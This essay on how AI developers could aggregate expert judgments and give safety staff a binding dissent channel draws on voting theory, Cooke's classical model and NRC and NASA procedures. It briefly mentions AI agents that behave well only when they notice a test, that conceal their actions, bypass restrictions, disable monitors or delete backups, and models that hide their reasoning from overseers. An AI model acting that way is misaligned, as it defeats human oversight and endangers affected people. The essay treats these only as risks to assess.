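The kind of mistakes she makes also matters. Here, a judge who is "right 80% of the time" misses 20% of dangerous agents and raises a false alarm about 20% of safe ones. In the earlier example, the engineer raised a false alarm about only 10% of safe agents, so her warning multiplied the odds of danger by eight instead of four. Her warning therefore has a weight of 2.08, just enough to outweigh the other four. A company that keeps records should count false alarms and missed dangers separately for this reason.

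### When people make the same mistakes

The three executives read the same summary, so if it misled one of them, it probably misled the others. In the extreme case, where they are always right or wrong together, their three opinions contain no more information than one and should together get a single weight of 0.405. The side favouring release then has a total weight of about 1.25, which is less than the engineer's 1.386.

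Shapley and Grofman recommend a similar method for real groups. A company using it would sort people into blocs whose members tend to make the same mistakes, work out each bloc's accuracy, and treat each bloc as one voter. Shapley and Grofman show that this very closely approximates the best rule even if small correlations remain between blocs.

People's errors can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or a hot or noisy room, none of which a secret ballot removes.

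According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, when *J* experts estimate a number and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, 50 engineers would be worth about 3.2 independent engineers, and a million would be worth about 3.3. A petition from 50 engineers who all rely on the same tests therefore deserves more weight as evidence than one engineer's warning, but far less than 50 times as much.

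Correlations of this size are realistic. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels with 698 experts in total and looked at where the true answer fell within each expert's range of estimates. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. If the formula applies to these panels, an average-sized panel of about 17 experts was worth between two and three independent experts.

The problem is harder when the shared evidence is misleading. Suppose an agent behaves well whenever it notices a test. Everyone who relies on the tests is more likely to be wrong than right about that agent, and adding testers makes a wrong majority more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Testers may be right about most agents, but a company can treat their errors as independent only if it considers the agents with misleading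 evidence separately, and testers are usually wrong about those agents. One more evaluator using a different method may help the company more than ten who repeat the engineer's tests.

### Prior odds and stakes

The weighted vote also started from even odds, as if half of all agents caused a serious failure. On that assumption, the odds that the agent is dangerous, given the five opinions, are 4/(1.5³ × 2.33), or about 0.51. The engineer therefore loses the vote even though there is a 34% probability that she is right.

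Whether 34% is too high depends on how bad a serious failure would be compared with needlessly holding back a good agent. If it would be 50 times as bad, the company should stop the release whenever the probability of failure is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore stop this one, despite the vote. That would be true even if the engineer had agreed with everyone else, because five favourable opinions would only have brought the probability down to about 3%.

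But few agents cause serious failures. If only 1 in 100 did so in the past, the company should start from a probability of 1%. The same five opinions then lower it to about 0.5%, and the release should go ahead.

| Probability of a serious failure before anyone reports | Afterwards, if the executives' errors are independent | Afterwards, if the executives share all their errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 53% |
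| 2% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

With a stopping point of about 2%, the company should stop the release in both cases in the top row and go ahead in both in the bottom row. Whether the executives count as three people or one changes the decision only in the middle row, which starts from the chief executive's original estimate.

Moving the starting point from 50% to 1% divides the odds of danger by 99, while lowering the engineer's accuracy from 80% to 70% divides them by only 1.7. The people in this case could therefore make more difference by looking up how many earlier agents had caused trouble than by arguing about how much weight to give her view.

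The mathematicians allow for this. Shapley and Grofman note that if one answer is more likely or more desirable from the start, the group should require a special majority for the other, without changing anyone's weight. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* shows that the best rule depends on the decision-maker's own preferences and biases and on how good the advisers are. It can be a simple majority, a single expert's decision or something in between. Nobody can calculate the figure of 50 from a track record, though, because it is a judgment about how bad the two outcomes are.

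### Cooke's classical model

Most experts can say how large a risk is and how unsure they are, so a vote is a crude way to collect what they know. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method he calls the classical model, which scores such estimates and turns the scores into weights. Governments and researchers have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

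Each expert answers the questions the organisation cares about, which nobody can answer yet, and a set of test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organisers know them or will soon find out. Cooke calls these test questions calibration variables. In one study, American food-safety experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

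For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low figure, which she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being under; a middle estimate, which it is equally likely to be above or below; and a high figure, which it has a 5% chance of being over. If she is well calibrated, about 90% of the true values will fall between her low and high figures, with about half of those above her middle estimates and half below.

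The calibration score, which Cooke prefers to call statistical accuracy, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored. For example, if 7 of 10 true answers fall outside someone's 90% ranges, a calibrated expert would have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of doing at least that badly.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so each expert also gets an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles this score. The organisers multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. If one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, and another scores 0.05 and 2, the products are 0.5 and 0.1, so the first gets 83% of the weight and the second 17%. In the usual version, anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight,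 and the organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the test questions.

In practice, calibration affects the weights much more than information does because it varies so much between experts. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) looked at 33 studies and reported that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 12 of the studies, the most commonly used version of the method gave one expert all the weight.

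Finally, the organisers use the weights to average the experts' full probability distributions on the questions they care about. Averaging the three numbers is simpler, but it can produce an answer that nobody believes. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. With equal weights, averaging their limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions puts most of the probability in the two ranges they gave.

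### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in their 33 studies, which date from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights got the higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 32. But this comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favors performance weights. So they also set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights then scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result that lopsided would be about 0.001.

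*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) is an update covering 49 studies and 530 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. On calibration alone, however, equal weights did slightly better on the unseen questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights did better overall because their ranges were narrower. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous system may not want to give up calibration for narrower ranges, because a range that is slightly too wide does less harm than one that leaves out a disaster.

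The update also tested whether the differences between experts were real or due to luck. For each panel, the researchers shuffled the answers to every question among the experts a thousand times. If no expert were consistently better than the others, the real experts' average calibration should have landed in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts really are better than others, though the researchers think there may be no real difference in about a fifth of the panels.

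Cooke has a stake in these comparisons, since he devised the method and co-wrote both papers. Other researchers have found weaker results. According to Colson and Cooke's review, Robert Clemen's early check found performance weights ahead in only 9 of 14 studies, and Lin and Cheng's later check of 40 studies found no significant difference.

Those checks left out one question at a time, and Colson and Cooke argue that this biases the results against performance weights. They imagine two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts get the same weight, and together they correctly predict 50%. If the checker removes one tail, the expert who expects heads gets four times the other's weight, and the weighted prediction gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The method looks bad because the checker has removed the evidence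 that would have corrected it. This is a good argument against those tests, but it also shows how much the weights can change when the record is short.

### Why a simple average is hard to beat

Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe a heated debate over performance weights in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. They report that equal weights often do quite well against more sophisticated methods, and that opponents of performance weights think stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to one such criticism, objects that the critics did not use the large public record of experts' scores. That record shows that differences exist, but a company still has to identify its own best judges, usually from a handful of questions.

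Suppose the engineer has judged ten earlier agents and was right about eight. The standard 95% confidence interval for her true accuracy is 44% to 97%, so her proper weight could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 3.7. With 100 judgments, 80 of them right, the range would narrow to between 0.9 and 1.9, but no developer has released 100 comparable agents for her to judge.

The weights from Cooke's method can also change greatly with the choice of test questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues then recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

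Wrong weights can make a group less accurate than equal weights would. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, the right weights raise accuracy from 87.7% to 92.7%. If the company mistakenly gives the extra weight to two of the weaker judges, accuracy falls to about 80%, a loss larger than the gain from the right weights. Equal weights avoid this risk, and they are close to the best possible weights when people are about equally good judges. Shapley and Grofman add that in large groups a simple majority may be nearly as good as the best weighted vote.

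The way an organisation combines estimates can matter more than the weights. Cooke and colleagues used a plain average of everyone's middle estimates as their benchmark. Its errors were typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking people how unsure they were and using the answers properly, which requires no test questions. In the study of ground beef, the plain average was 533, while both ways of combining the distributions came close to the true figure of 200.

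Cooke goes further, concluding from his 40 larger panels that anyone who wants better forecasts should look for better experts rather than bigger crowds. In those panels, averaging everybody's middle estimates was barely better than picking one expert at random. But the measure he used, the average percentage error, depends heavily on a few enormous mistakes, including one estimate that was wrong by a factor of about 100 million. His data are strong evidence against averaging middle estimates. They are weaker evidence on whether a company that has already asked for full distributions should weight them equally or unequally.

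A company without much of a record can sensibly start with equal weights for independent sources, so that the three executives count as roughly one, and adjust the weights slowly as results come in. It could also let people exchange evidence before they give their final estimates. In the procedure that Hanea and colleagues tested, participants make a private estimate, see and discuss everyone else's, and then make a second estimate anonymously. Discussion makes people's errors more alike, which reduces the value of having several judges. But an executive who has looked through the engineer's 28 worrying runs with her is a better judge than one who has read a summary, and that improvement may well outweigh the loss.

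### Bridgewater's weighted votes

The American hedge fund Bridgewater Associates has tried to weight its employees' opinions every day. Its founder, Ray Dalio, describes these "believability-weighted" decisions in his book *Principles* (2017). During meetings, employees use an app called the Dot Collector to rate each other on dozens of qualities. When they vote on a question, the app shows the unweighted result next to one that gives more weight to people rated higher on the relevant qualities. Dalio considers people believable on a subject if they have repeatedly succeeded at it and can explain how.

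This resembles the log-odds rule, except that much of a person's weight comes from colleagues' impressions of her instead of scored predictions. Hanea and colleagues think organisations should base weights only on performance, not on measures such as peer ratings. Shapley and Grofman are more hopeful about peer ratings. They suggest that where no record of success exists, experts can rate each other and a repeated calculation can turn the ratings into estimates of competence. These estimates reflect how competent people seem to their colleagues, so the method would do little for a tester whom everyone underestimates.

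There is little independent evidence that Bridgewater's system improves its decisions. The favourable account is mostly Dalio's own. The fund made a great deal of money for its clients over several decades, but that could be due to its trading models or the people it hired. A fair test would check, across several hundred past votes with known results, whether the weighted vote was right more often than the head count. Bridgewater should have the data, but it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. Even a good result might not carry over to AI safety, because engineers may never find out whether they were right, as investors usually do.

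### Test questions for an AI developer

A developer could write its own test questions about things that nobody at the company knows yet but everyone will know within a few months. Some could be about evaluations that staff haven't run, such as how many times the agent will bypass a restriction in 500 new test runs. Others could be about incidents, such as how many customers will report an unauthorised change to their systems in the first 90 days. The company could also ask about red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. For example, how many hours will an outside team need to get past the agent's monitor?

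The engineer, the executives and the evaluator would each give a low, middle and high figure for every question. The studies that Colson and Cooke examined used between 7 and 17 test questions, and a developer that tests its models every week could produce that many in a month.

The choice of questions would affect who gets the most weight. The engineer would probably do best on questions about evaluations, and an executive who talks to customers might do best on questions about incident reports. Evaluation questions are the easiest to write and the quickest to settle, so a company might use only those, and then weight the engineer's guess about hospital deaths by her record of predicting test results. It would be better to keep a separate score for each subject and use it only for that subject.

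Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding. Cooke and colleagues say that the ice-sheet researchers spent longer agreeing on good test questions than inventing them, and that the hardest part is often finding an analyst who can explain the method to the people in charge. A manager who can't explain the weights to her boss is unlikely to use them. The test questions have some value even if the company never calculates a weight, because they would show its staff and executives how well calibrated they are. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in their 33 studies were statistically accurate.

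### Common events and rare ones

All of these questions are about frequent events, while the most important safety concerns are about events that have happened rarely or never. Skill at predicting frequent events may not carry over to catastrophes, because people have had little or no practice at predicting them.

The scores also provide little information about extreme events. Cooke's calibration score depends on how often the truth falls outside an expert's 90% range, but not on how far outside. If two experts each miss once in ten questions, one narrowly and the other by a factor of a thousand, they can get the same score. The second miss matters more to a company worried about disasters. Such misses do occur: Cooke found that the average of experts' percentage errors doesn't stabilize as more forecasts come in, because ever larger errors keep appearing.

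A developer can partly solve this problem by dividing a rare event into steps that are common enough to test. Suppose a serious accident at a hospital requires the agent to do something destructive, the monitor to miss it and the hospital's backups to fail. The best judges of each step put the chances over the next year at 7%, 10% and 20%. If the three failures are independent, the chance of an accident is 7% × 10% × 20%, or 0.14%, far below the stopping point of 2%.

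But the failures may have a common cause. An agent that can get round a restriction may also be able to disable the monitor and delete the backups. If the last two failures always accompany the first, the chance of an accident is 7%, or 50 times higher, and the release should stop. The company could not tell from good scores on each step which figure is closer to the truth. It would also need test questions about several safeguards failing at once, which it could answer by having a red team attack all the safeguards together.

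## How technical staff get a say that managers cannot ignore

A company with too few records to calculate how much weight each person's judgment should get can still make a rule about what happens when an engineer objects. The rule only has to specify who investigates the objection, who must answer it, and what gets recorded.

### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has had a formal dissent channel for decades. Under the programme's directive (NRC, 2023), any employee or contractor who disagrees with an established agency position may file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). She should normally talk to the managers concerned first. Her written statement has to identify the position she disputes, explain what could happen if the agency keeps to it, and propose an alternative. A manager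 can file for her to protect her identity, but the programme doesn't accept fully anonymous filings.

A programme manager has ten business days to check that the issue qualifies and another ten to try to settle it informally. If that fails, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people who know the subject. If the filer supplied a list of candidates, one member comes from it. Nobody on the panel should have authority over her, and the agency tries to leave out anyone who helped to form the disputed position. The panel writes a summary of her concerns and asks her to agree to it, which makes the panel less likely to misrepresent her argument. The panel then has 75 business days to report.

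The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally decides, and must send the filer written reasons. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. Contractors can't appeal. The agency aims to finish the original case in 135 business days, a little over six months, and an appeal in 77 more. The filer can ask the agency to publish the case file. If she loses, she still has to do any work the decision assigns her.

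The directive instructs panels to ignore the filer's qualifications and motives. A panel with the right specialists and 75 days can check the argument directly, so the filer's record adds little. A chief executive who can't check a warning himself does have to consider how reliable its author is.

The weak point is that the decision-maker may be judging his own office's work. The appeal, a fairly recent addition, partly corrects this. A review panel recommended it in NRC (2002), along with steps to reduce the fear of retaliation.

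### Who uses it, and who is afraid to

NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004 and 24 decisions, but didn't report how many decisions favored the filer. The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine felt that management had heard them, seven said the process had added value to the final decision, and six said they had received an award. These results are good, but the survey excluded filers who had left the agency, including any who left because they were unhappy with the process.

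The staff as a whole were less sure. Only 15% said they would be unwilling to use the process, but 18% worried that it could affect their careers, 46% didn't know whether it would, and about a third weren't worried. An Inspector General's audit in 2000, *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, had already found a strong belief among staff that filing would harm their careers.

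A later survey of filers had much worse results. Utility Dive, citing Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that everyone who answered in 2016 felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. Lochbaum writes in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that the NRC blacked out some of the survey results in the copy of its study that it sent him. In rejecting an appeal for the full text, the NRC argued that if "all" or "none" of the filers had given some answer, readers would know what each of them thought. That privacy concern is reasonable, but it makes the agency most likely to withhold the most alarming results.

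These answers don't prove retaliation, because people who lose an argument may blame later disappointments on having lost. But a false belief about retaliation can silence staff as effectively as a true one. An NRC report quoted in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) makes the same point.

The number of filings can't show whether the programme works either, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Harrison (2018) makes this point in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal review that gathered more than 400 concerns about the agency's dissent procedures. The people he interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep these procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to be heard. That may be good for morale, but if a dissent channel never changed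 a decision in many years, an engineer could reasonably suspect that the channel wasn't working rather than that the managers were always right.

### A good answer that comes too late

An employee can file a DPO only after the agency has adopted a position. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers documents still in draft. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case in which one of the two emergency diesel generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC approved both requests, and at least one staff member filed a formal objection. On a schedule of 135 business days, the 62 days would have run out long before the objector got an answer.

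Appeals take longer still. A DPO about how the NRC planned to close a long-running safety issue was filed on 6 October 2008. The papers in NRC (2010) indicate that the case went to the Executive Director on appeal only in mid-July 2009, more than nine months later.

In March 2026 the agency cut its target time for a DPO from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case will work on nothing else, and a screening tool will rank issues by their importance for safety so that the more important ones get more resources. Mike King, the Executive Director, said many of the disputes "are not all that safety significant".

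A quick answer helps a dissenter much more than a slow one, and King is right that nobody should spend years on a trivial dispute. But the reform also responds to a law and a presidential order intended to make licensing more efficient, and ranking an issue before anyone has investigated it is risky. If the Challenger engineers had filed a complaint about O-rings in 1984, a screener might well have ranked it low, since hundreds of other parts had the same official rating. In two trials of the new non-concurrence process, cases took an average of 7.5 business days, so the process can be fast, but two cases are far too few to judge the quality of the answers.

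### NASA after Columbia

NASA requires technical agreement before a project accepts a risk, so an engineer doesn't always have to start a dispute. The rule came out of the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the foam damage, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had before the Challenger launch.

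The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and rule on every request to waive one. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Before the accident, the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to act as a check on it.

NASA later divided the job among technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Under its rules for space flight projects, a project manager who wants to accept a significant risk to safety or the mission needs these authorities' formal agreement. If lives are at risk, the people who would take the risk, or their representative, must also consent. The manager remains responsible for the project but can't waive a safety requirement alone. If an authority refuses, the dispute moves to higher management, and the NASA Administrator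 can settle it.

Any member of a project team can also use NASA's formal dissent process. NASA expects someone who disagrees with a decision either to support it anyway or, if the issue is important enough, to ask for a higher review. The dissenter and the manager then write a joint document with the facts they agree on, the points they dispute, and each side's reasons and recommendation. They present it together to the next level of management. The written decision goes into the project's records, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the Administrator.

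In the invented case, that document would probably be short. The engineer and the executives would agree on what happened in the 400 test runs. They would disagree about whether the vague reports count as concealment and about how much concealment a hospital should tolerate. A board member could read it in five minutes and see that more testing would not resolve the second disagreement.

The best-known test of NASA's system came in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, went on record against launching the shuttle Discovery before engineers had fixed a foam hazard on its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait for rescue at the space station, so NASA was risking a vehicle rather than lives. The two officials accepted this and didn't appeal. Discovery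 flew in July and returned safely.

Griffin, the head of the agency, heard the objection before the launch and gave a reason that others could examine, though one safe flight doesn't show that he was right. Before Challenger, the objection to launching stopped at the middle managers who had dismissed it.

There is much less evidence about how well the process works on ordinary days. Harrison compared dissent programmes and found that NASA measured the performance of its own only through questions in staff surveys. Harrison also found that NASA let staff file anonymously and had an ombudsman, and recommended one for the NRC. Technical authorities can also fail quietly by agreeing to one exception after another, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings, and a separate budget would not have prevented that.

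### What an AI developer could copy

AI developers could easily copy the joint document, written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the engineer's chain of command. None of these needs a track record or takes the final decision away from the chief executive. Developers could also pay their safety testers from a budget that the product teams don't control.

The NRC's experience suggests that such a channel would not overwhelm executives with objections. Staff use the agency's two formal procedures about ten times a year at most, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Some staff may hold back out of fear, but even several times as many cases would be manageable.

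Speed is a bigger problem. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after Astra, so a six-month review would often end after the model was out of date. An AI developer would need something closer to the NRC's new timetable, and it would have to delay the release while the panel worked. Otherwise, the harm the panel was asked to assess would often have already happened. A two-week delay is a real drawback, but a small one compared with a bad release, and the company could limit it by requiring a documented test result before the delay begins.

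A fair panel would also be harder to find at an AI developer. The NRC has no product to sell and employs many specialists who had no part in a given decision. At an AI developer, the few people who understand a new model may have helped build it, and many will own shares in the company. Giving one of the three seats to an outside evaluator would help.

NASA's technical authorities have decades of engineering standards to enforce, but there is no accepted standard for how often an AI agent may conceal what it did. An AI company's technical authority would have to rely on its own judgment, so its refusal would be more like a personal veto. The company could first write some requirements, such as a maximum rate of concealment, and let the authority rule on exceptions.

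NASA's rule about consent is the hardest for AI developers to copy. An astronaut knows the risk and can refuse to fly, but a patient may never learn that an AI agent runs the hospital's computers.

### What AI staff have asked for

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked them not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. A few weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped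 the condition.

The signers' best argument was that ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They still asked for less than the NRC provides, because an anonymous route to the board doesn't oblige anyone to answer.

Developers have since adopted some of this. OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline and a promise not to retaliate. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could report breaches anonymously, and the company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns. But these channels mostly suit someone who has seen a colleague break a rule. Neither company appears to have published a procedure with an independent panel, a deadline and an appeal for an engineer who thinks that everyone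 followed the rules but reached the wrong decision.

Brookings proposes giving staff a collective voice by letting them elect a board member or form a works council, an elected body that advises executives and is common in countries such as Germany. The council could insist that the company consult the people a product affects or adopt technical safeguards.

Unlike an individual dissenter, a council can raise a concern without revealing who first had it, and it continues to exist after one complaint. But a council represents all employees, whatever their expertise, so sales staff could outvote safety researchers. Employees may also share the company's financial interests. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and he did. Brookings rightly counts this as a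 sign of staff power, but many of those employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. A board member elected by staff would probably have voted with them.

### What 1,386 signatures show

The open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the largest collective warning so far from AI staff. It asked the US government to pace AI development so that safety research could keep up. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, put the total at 1,386. In a post quoted in the newsletter thezvi, she guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers.

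Some of the 90% of staff who did not sign the letter may have agreed with its position but feared for their jobs, disliked the wording or never seen it. A 9% signature rate could mean that 10% of staff agreed and nine in ten of them signed, or that 36% agreed and only a quarter of them signed.

The count shows that more than a thousand people with inside knowledge were worried enough to sign, which may have carried some risk. This is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments would be, because many signers had heard the same arguments and read about the same attack on Hugging Face. A recruiter's signature also counts the same as that of someone who examined the agents' logs.

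A company could survey a random sample of its staff anonymously to find out what they think. With 200 replies, the result would usually be within about 7 percentage points of the figure for all staff, provided that nearly everyone in the sample answered. The company could also ask each person how probable they think serious harm is, and compare the safety researchers' answers with everyone else's.

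An open letter triggers no formal review, and executives can ignore it without giving a reason. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed pacing. But *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times article carrying Wall Street Journal reporting, places their endorsement after an Anthropic researcher's widely read resignation, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

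### Fear makes silence misleading

A right to object is of little use to an engineer who expects to lose her job for objecting. Her silence also misleads executives, who treat a lack of warnings as good news.

This effect can be large, as in the earlier invented example, where 2% of agents would cause a serious failure and engineers warn about 80% of those and 10% of the rest. An agent that draws no warning then has about a 0.5% chance of causing a serious failure. If fear stops half of all warnings, that chance rises to about 1.3%. An executive who doesn't know that his staff are afraid will still assume it is 0.5%, so he will underestimate the risk by almost two thirds.

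He would make this mistake even if he had never punished anyone, as long as his staff thought he might. A promise not to retaliate therefore does little unless employees can see that the company keeps it. The NRC's awards to some of its dissenters are a sensible way to try to show this, as was the ceremony on the aircraft carrier for the seaman who had lost a tool.

### What the law protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was among the first laws to address the complaint in the 2024 letter that many dangers are legal. It applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes.

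| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, as extended by the AI Act | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Not law |
| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
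| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, certain security weaknesses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior |

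SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let covered employees report such dangers anonymously. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least quarterly. This is the closest legal equivalent to a dissent channel at an AI developer, though it has no independent panel or appeal.

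SB 53's protection is narrow. A "catastrophic risk" is, roughly, the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The engineer in the invented case is probably a covered employee because she tests agents, but SB 53 may not protect her if she warns that her agent will shut down one hospital and that a patient will die. SB 53 wouldn't cover a colleague in customer support who noticed the same problem, although older Californian law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct.

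The EU directive covers far more people, but only when they report a breach of the law. Someone could report that a developer had skipped a risk assessment that the AI Act requires. If the developer had done the assessment properly but reached a conclusion that person thought reckless, there might be no breach to report.

Both laws make it easier to prove retaliation. An employer can almost always name another reason for a dismissal, but under SB 53, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

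### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI did give another reason when it dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in October 2026. The dispute grew out of a suspected leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and safety staff read it for signs of trouble. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on why companies should preserve the ability to read this reasoning, and by August Balesni had helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that remove it.

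According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped the nonprofit evaluator METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

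The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article. Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak says the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She replies that the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

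OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three broke its policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. In a public statement quoted by CBS News, OpenAI said that it tolerates "good-faith mistakes" and that the breach of trust was larger than the researchers' letter describes.

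In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, they ask the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, stop making its models harder to monitor, and protect open discussion between its staff and outside researchers, with clear rules for it. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with all three requests. That makes it less likely that it fired them for holding these views, but a company can easily say it agrees, and it can share an employee's aims and still resent how she pursues them.

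Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the evidence. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which information the three mishandled or which policies they broke, and the three say they never received a written explanation. It would also help to know whether OpenAI dismissed other people for the same conduct. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues used them and kept their jobs, the messages alone don't explain his dismissal. But a company investigating a serious leak has good reason to worry about deleted conversations with the suspected leaker, and it may have legal reasons to keep the details private.

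SB 53 might not have helped Korbak and Balesni much. Their work probably made them covered employees, and the law could protect concerns they raised with their superiors. But METR and Greenblatt are not on its list of people an employee may report to. A safety researcher who tells an outside evaluator about a danger therefore has less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even if her company has asked her to work with that evaluator.

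Later in October OpenAI referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, which partly meets the first request. It does not appear to have published the rules for talking to outsiders that the researchers asked for, or more evidence for its account. OpenAI could let an independent arbitrator examine that evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion, which would protect its secrets and still tell remaining staff whether their colleagues were fired for leaking or for speaking up.

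## How weighting by expertise can entrench insiders

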